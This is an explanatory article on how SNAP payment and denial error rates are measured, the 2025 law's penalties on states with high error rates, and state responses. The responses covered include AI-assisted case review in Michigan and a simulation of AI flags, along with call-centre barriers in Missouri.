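Payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ all benefits paid

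Suppose four families should each get $200. One gets $260, one gets $250, one gets $120, and the state wrongly refuses the fourth. The $50 overpayment is within the tolerance, so only the $60 overpayment and the $80 underpayment count as errors. The error rate is $140 out of the $630 paid, or 22 per cent. The wrongful refusal does not affect the rate. If the state had wrongly refused the underpaid family too, the rate would have been $60 out of $510, or 12 per cent.

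The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion, for the 2025 fiscal year. USDA (2025) reported 10.93 per cent for the previous year and noted that the rate does not measure fraud. In *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (2026), Bergh and Rosenbaum divide the 2025 rate into overpayments of 9.28 per cent and underpayments of 1.33 per cent. They add that most overpayments went to households that qualified for benefits but received too much.

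Unlike the inclusion errors of a PMT, the payment error rate counts dollars instead of households. It also compares payments with SNAP's own rules, so it measures only execution errors.

### What the 44 per cent figure means

The review of refusals measures the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which is the share of denials, suspensions and terminations in which the state made at least one mistake, either in the decision or in how it handled the case. The national rate was 43.81 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), and state rates ranged from 7 per cent in South Dakota to 82 per cent in Georgia. In June 2026, the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) still listed the 2024 rate as the most recent national figure.

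USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the rate of 44.5 per cent for 2023. One case can have several faults.

| Fault | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The decision was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice was inaccurate, unclear or incomplete | 22% |
| The state acted too early or too late | 16% |
| The state sent the notice late or not at all | 11% |

A state that correctly refuses an applicant but leaves a required sentence out of the letter has made an error by this measure.

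Magesh and colleagues, who ran the Colorado trial, write that 44 per cent of SNAP denials are incorrect. They cite the federal page on CAPER, which they date to 2023, but the figure matches the national rate for the 2022 fiscal year, so it includes correct refusals with late or unclear notices. The 17 per cent rate from 2023 is a better measure of wrong decisions. Even some of those households may not have qualified, for example if the state gave the wrong reason for refusing them.

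CAPER is a share of refusals and terminations, but it is also often mistaken for a share of eligible people. FRAC, for example, writes that in states with a rate above 50 per cent, more than half of eligible applicants and recipients have wrongly lost or been refused benefits. The rate cannot show this, because it leaves out the eligible people the state approved. Suppose that 1,000 eligible and 400 ineligible households apply, and the state wrongly refuses 80 of the eligible households and correctly refuses all 400 ineligible ones. Then 80 of its 480 refusals are wrong, or 17 per cent, but it has refused only 8 per cent of eligible applicants.

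### What the 2025 law rewards

H.R. 1, the budget law President Trump signed in July 2025, makes states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more pay part of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. The table uses Bergh and Rosenbaum's count of states by their 2025 error rates.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing | 9 |
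| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | Nothing until at least October 2028 | 6, and Washington, DC |

For the first year, a state can use its 2026 rate instead if it is lower. Bergh and Rosenbaum, whose think tank wants Congress to repeal the rule, estimate that states will pay about $9 billion that year.

Congress may still change the date. A bill that a Senate committee approved in 2026 would delay the start, but the version the House passed would not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill*. An August draft by the committee's chairman would have moved the start to October 2028, according to the Service's *Senate Committee Chairman's New Farm Bill Draft* (2026).

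The delay for states with the highest error rates can penalise improvement. New Jersey reduced its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 per cent in a year and may now owe about $100 million. If its rate had not fallen, it would have owed nothing in the first year. Ballotpedia reports that an official in New Mexico, where the rate is 16.81 per cent, described a "strategic approach" to the timing of corrections, because reducing errors too early could raise the state's costs.

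Most states, though, would save a lot of money by removing errors. Michigan's error rate of 9.89 per cent would cost it about $300 million, or 10 per cent of roughly $3 billion in benefits. Getting below 8 per cent would halve that cost, saving $150 million. The state would have to remove about $57 million of payment errors to get there, so it would save about $2.60 for each dollar of error removed.

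A state can remove an error by paying the family the right amount or by no longer paying the family at all. The error rate falls when the families who leave have more errors than average. Refusing eligible families at random would not lower it, because total errors and total benefits would fall in the same proportion. Suppose that a fifth of benefits go to families with complicated incomes, whose error rate is 40 per cent, and the rest go to families with a rate of 3.25 per cent. The overall rate is 10.6 per cent. If new paperwork drives away half of the families with complicated incomes, the overall rate falls to 7.3 per cent and the state's share of costs falls from 15 to 5 per cent, although no family's payment has become more accurate.

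The families at risk would probably include many with jobs. State analysts at the workshop called income the biggest source of errors and suggested reviewing households with at least three members and more than $1,500 in income.

Some parts of the system work against wrongful denial. Underpayments above the tolerance count towards the payment error rate, which discourages states from paying families much less than they are due. States with a CAPER above the national average must also write an improvement plan. But FRAC points out that Congress ended bonuses for low rates of wrongful denial in 2018, and that a state that refused every applicant would have no payment errors. The law therefore rewards some wrongful denials, even if no official intends them.

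### How states have responded

In May and June 2026, the Urban Institute and APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, surveyed state SNAP agencies about their efforts to reduce payment errors. Thirty-nine replied. Almost all were updating staff training or considering it, which could reduce errors without turning anyone away. But 29 were also relying less on applicants' own statements or considering it, and 15 said they had put less emphasis on paying benefits on time. Eleven said the new costs could lead to narrower eligibility policies, and four said they could lead to pausing or leaving SNAP.

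Asking for more proof can prevent an overpayment, but it also adds a step at which an eligible family can fail. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* reports an APHSA official's view that this trade-off is old but that the money now at stake makes it harder. Simpler rules can reduce staff time and the number of families who briefly lose benefits, but they may also allow more errors.

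Arizona had by far the largest fall in SNAP recipients. The number dropped from about 925,000 in January 2025 to 435,196 in April 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which links the fall to the new importance of payment errors. Louisiana had the second-largest decline, at 20 per cent, and the national total fell by 9 per cent between July 2025 and February 2026. Arizona had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then required more documents. Some applicants said officials told them to get a signed statement that nobody else lived in their home. The state has since dropped its general requirement for proof of who lives in a household.

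State officials say enrollment fell because they quickly introduced H.R. 1's other changes, including stricter work requirements, but ProPublica found in interviews that eligible people had also been refused. CBPP, Bergh and Rosenbaum's think tank, notes that unemployment in Arizona rose over the same period, so people probably did not leave because they had found work. A spokesman for the state agency that runs SNAP told the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) that most of the law's impact had already occurred. He added that the governor had requested money for 146 more employees at the agency, partly to reduce delays.

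The caseload figures do not show how many people who left were still eligible, or how many left because of the error penalty. Every state faced the same law, and most lost far fewer recipients, so the penalty alone cannot explain the drop in Arizona's caseload. Arizona's document requirements are stronger evidence because they show how a drive for accuracy could exclude an eligible family.

Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew their eligibility twice as often. This lets the states correct outdated income records sooner, but it also makes eligible families more likely to lose benefits because they missed a letter.

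### A simulation of checks before payment

States can also reduce errors by having an experienced worker check a case before the first payment. Staff cannot check every detail of every case, so 16 of the states in the survey used tools that flag high-risk cases. Thirty-two were using or considering AI or automation. One state's model checks for suspiciously round numbers in items such as mortgage payments and insurance premiums. The state asks caseworkers to review the cases the model flags but does not require them to.

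In November 2026, Chohlas-Wood used federal audit records to compare three ways of directing these checks.

1. **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by the chance of an error, using traits such as household size, income and housing costs. It does not show where the error is, so a reviewer searches chosen parts of the case, such as earnings. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of correcting whatever errors it contains.
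2. **AI flags.** A language model compares the documents with the caseworker's entries, the calculations and the state's instructions, then points to specific discrepancies. It flags 80 per cent of the errors that the file could reveal, and 80 per cent of its flags are real errors. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time.
3. **Both.** Reviewers check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

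Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, DC) started with simulated rates of 6 per cent or more. Risk scores alone could bring 25 of them below 6 per cent, AI flags alone could do so for 19, and the two combined could do so for 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination could reach the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination.

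All the figures for the AI's accuracy are assumptions. No language model read a case file in the study. A short calculation shows how much depends on them. With the assumed values, correcting one error from flags takes

5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8) = 7.8 minutes

If a third of the unflagged parts that reviewers search contain an error, each correction takes about 60 minutes (10 ÷ (0.33 × 0.5)). But if only 20 per cent of the AI's flags were real, each correction from a flag would take 31 minutes instead of 7.8. Chohlas-Wood varied the share of errors that the AI detects, but did not separately vary the share of flags that are real.

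The cost of ordinary checks matters just as much. When Chohlas-Wood reduced the time for each part from 10 minutes to five, risk scores cost 3.5 times as much as the combination instead of seven times. Even five minutes may be too long, since experienced caseworkers in a state case study that the paper cites checked both earned and unearned income in less than five minutes, or about 2.5 minutes for each part. If the ratio kept falling in proportion and quick checks worked as well as slow ones, risk scores would cost less than twice as much as the combination. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions in every test that Chohlas-Wood ran, so the finding that it costs less is more secure than any estimate of how much less.

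#### Errors that leave no trace

An AI that reads a case file can detect that a caseworker typed $1,200 when the payslip shows $2,100, but not a second job that the applicant never mentioned and no document refers to. Chohlas-Wood therefore assumed that the AI would miss unreported income, however accurate it was. In California, it could still find enough other errors to bring the error rate below 6 per cent quickly. In Massachusetts, it ran out of errors it could detect before the rate reached that target, and reviewers had to search cases without its help.

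The study had to use the cause that auditors recorded for each error to infer whether the case file would reveal it. When Chohlas-Wood limited the AI to mistakes in policy, data entry and calculation, the number of jurisdictions it could bring below 6 per cent on its own fell from 19 to 14. It could bring all 27 below that level if it also detected information that applicants had withheld or misstated, but that would require evidence from outside the file. Staff at the workshop also warned that interviewers may be reluctant to ask some questions, and that an AI tool may not detect the omission.

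#### Households missing from the data

The public audit records leave out recipients whom auditors found ineligible. Their whole benefit is an overpayment, so the simulation omits some of the largest errors. The error rates calculated from the public file were lower than the official ones in 52 of 53 jurisdictions, which makes the 6 per cent target look easier to reach.

The records also leave out everyone whom a state refused. The simulation can therefore show how a check might correct payments to eligible recipients, including underpayments, but not whether it would cause or prevent wrongful denials. Chohlas-Wood warns that false flags could lead to delays and more requests for documents, and recommends that pilots measure both. A state could run the same AI on refusals before sending them and catch some exclusion errors that a check on approvals would miss, but the payment error rate gives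 it no financial reason to do so.

### Michigan's AI case reader

Michigan already uses a tool of this kind. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, senior official David Knezek told state senators that staff can manually review only a small number of cases, but the AI case reader can scan every case before payment and direct reviewers to those most likely to contain an error. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI. The department also uses software that reads documents such as payslips and enters the figures, which staff can verify.

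The plan reminded critics of MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to automate reviews of unemployment claims. In the system's first two years, the state accused more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation and demanded about five times what it had paid them. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraud and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

Part of the problem was that MiDAS averaged a person's earnings over a period instead of looking at each pay cheque. Suppose a man earns $1,200 in six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the next six. Averaged over all 12 weeks, his earnings are $100 a week, so he seems to have hidden income while unemployed. MiDAS treated any discrepancy, however small, as fraud and gave people 10 days to respond.

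The department responds to these concerns that eligibility staff make every SNAP decision and the AI only flags discrepancies for them. It also says the tool runs in a secure state system and applicants are told the state may check their information through data matching and reviews.

Human decisions are a safeguard if staff have the time and confidence to reject a bad flag. But the answer does not address how often the flags are right, and the department gave Michigan Advance no error rates. Michele Gilman, a law professor, asked how well the state had tested the tool and warned that reviewers may defer to it. Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although payment errors include honest mistakes by families and by the state. One of the faults of MiDAS was that it failed to distinguish such mistakes from fraud.

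Michigan could measure the tool's precision by recording whether reviewers find an error in each flagged case, and estimate how many errors the tool misses by auditing a random sample of unflagged cases. The state should also count wrongful refusals, since its case and procedural error rate (CAPER) was already 49.83 per cent in 2024, above the national rate.

### Applicants lost in phone queues

Even a complete audit of SNAP decisions would miss some of the eligible people who go without. Daw and colleagues describe applicants in Missouri who called 10 or 20 times without getting through. Nearly half of the state's denials came from uncompleted interviews. A court ruled that the state had violated the applicants' right to a fair procedure, in what Daw and colleagues believe was the first such ruling against a call centre. Whether these applicants got benefits depended partly on whether someone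 answered the phone, though no rule or algorithm had singled them out.

According to the Food Research & Action Center, when applicants miss the interview because they could not reach a caseworker, reviewers class the denial as proper. It therefore does not count as an error in the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which in Missouri was 22 per cent in 2024, about half the national rate. The payment error rate also misses these applicants, because they receive no payment. Neither rate counts people who give up before applying.

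Standard formulas for staffing a call centre can underestimate the problem because they assume that people who hang up do not call back, as many SNAP applicants do. If a share a of callers hang up and a share r of those try again, then

Total calls = new callers ÷ (1 − a × r)

At Missouri's abandonment rate of 32 per cent, 1,000 new callers would make about 1,470 calls if they all kept trying until somebody answered. At a rate of 50 per cent, they would make 2,000. These estimates assume a fixed abandonment rate, but in a real queue the rate would rise as the extra calls lengthened the wait.

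Missouri had 200 to 300 staff divided between interviews and other work. It estimated that it would need more than 400 working only on calls to answer 80 per cent of them within two minutes. Daw and colleagues' model, which includes repeat calls, suggests that the state could get the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or required families to renew less often. Illinois and Georgia have instead doubled the number of renewals, which may lengthen their queues.

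A state that used an AI interviewer would need to judge it by how many eligible people complete an application as well as by the accuracy of its decisions. To estimate how many eligible people gave up on the phone, auditors could match abandoned calls to applications that later lapsed, then contact a random sample of those callers and check whether they qualified.
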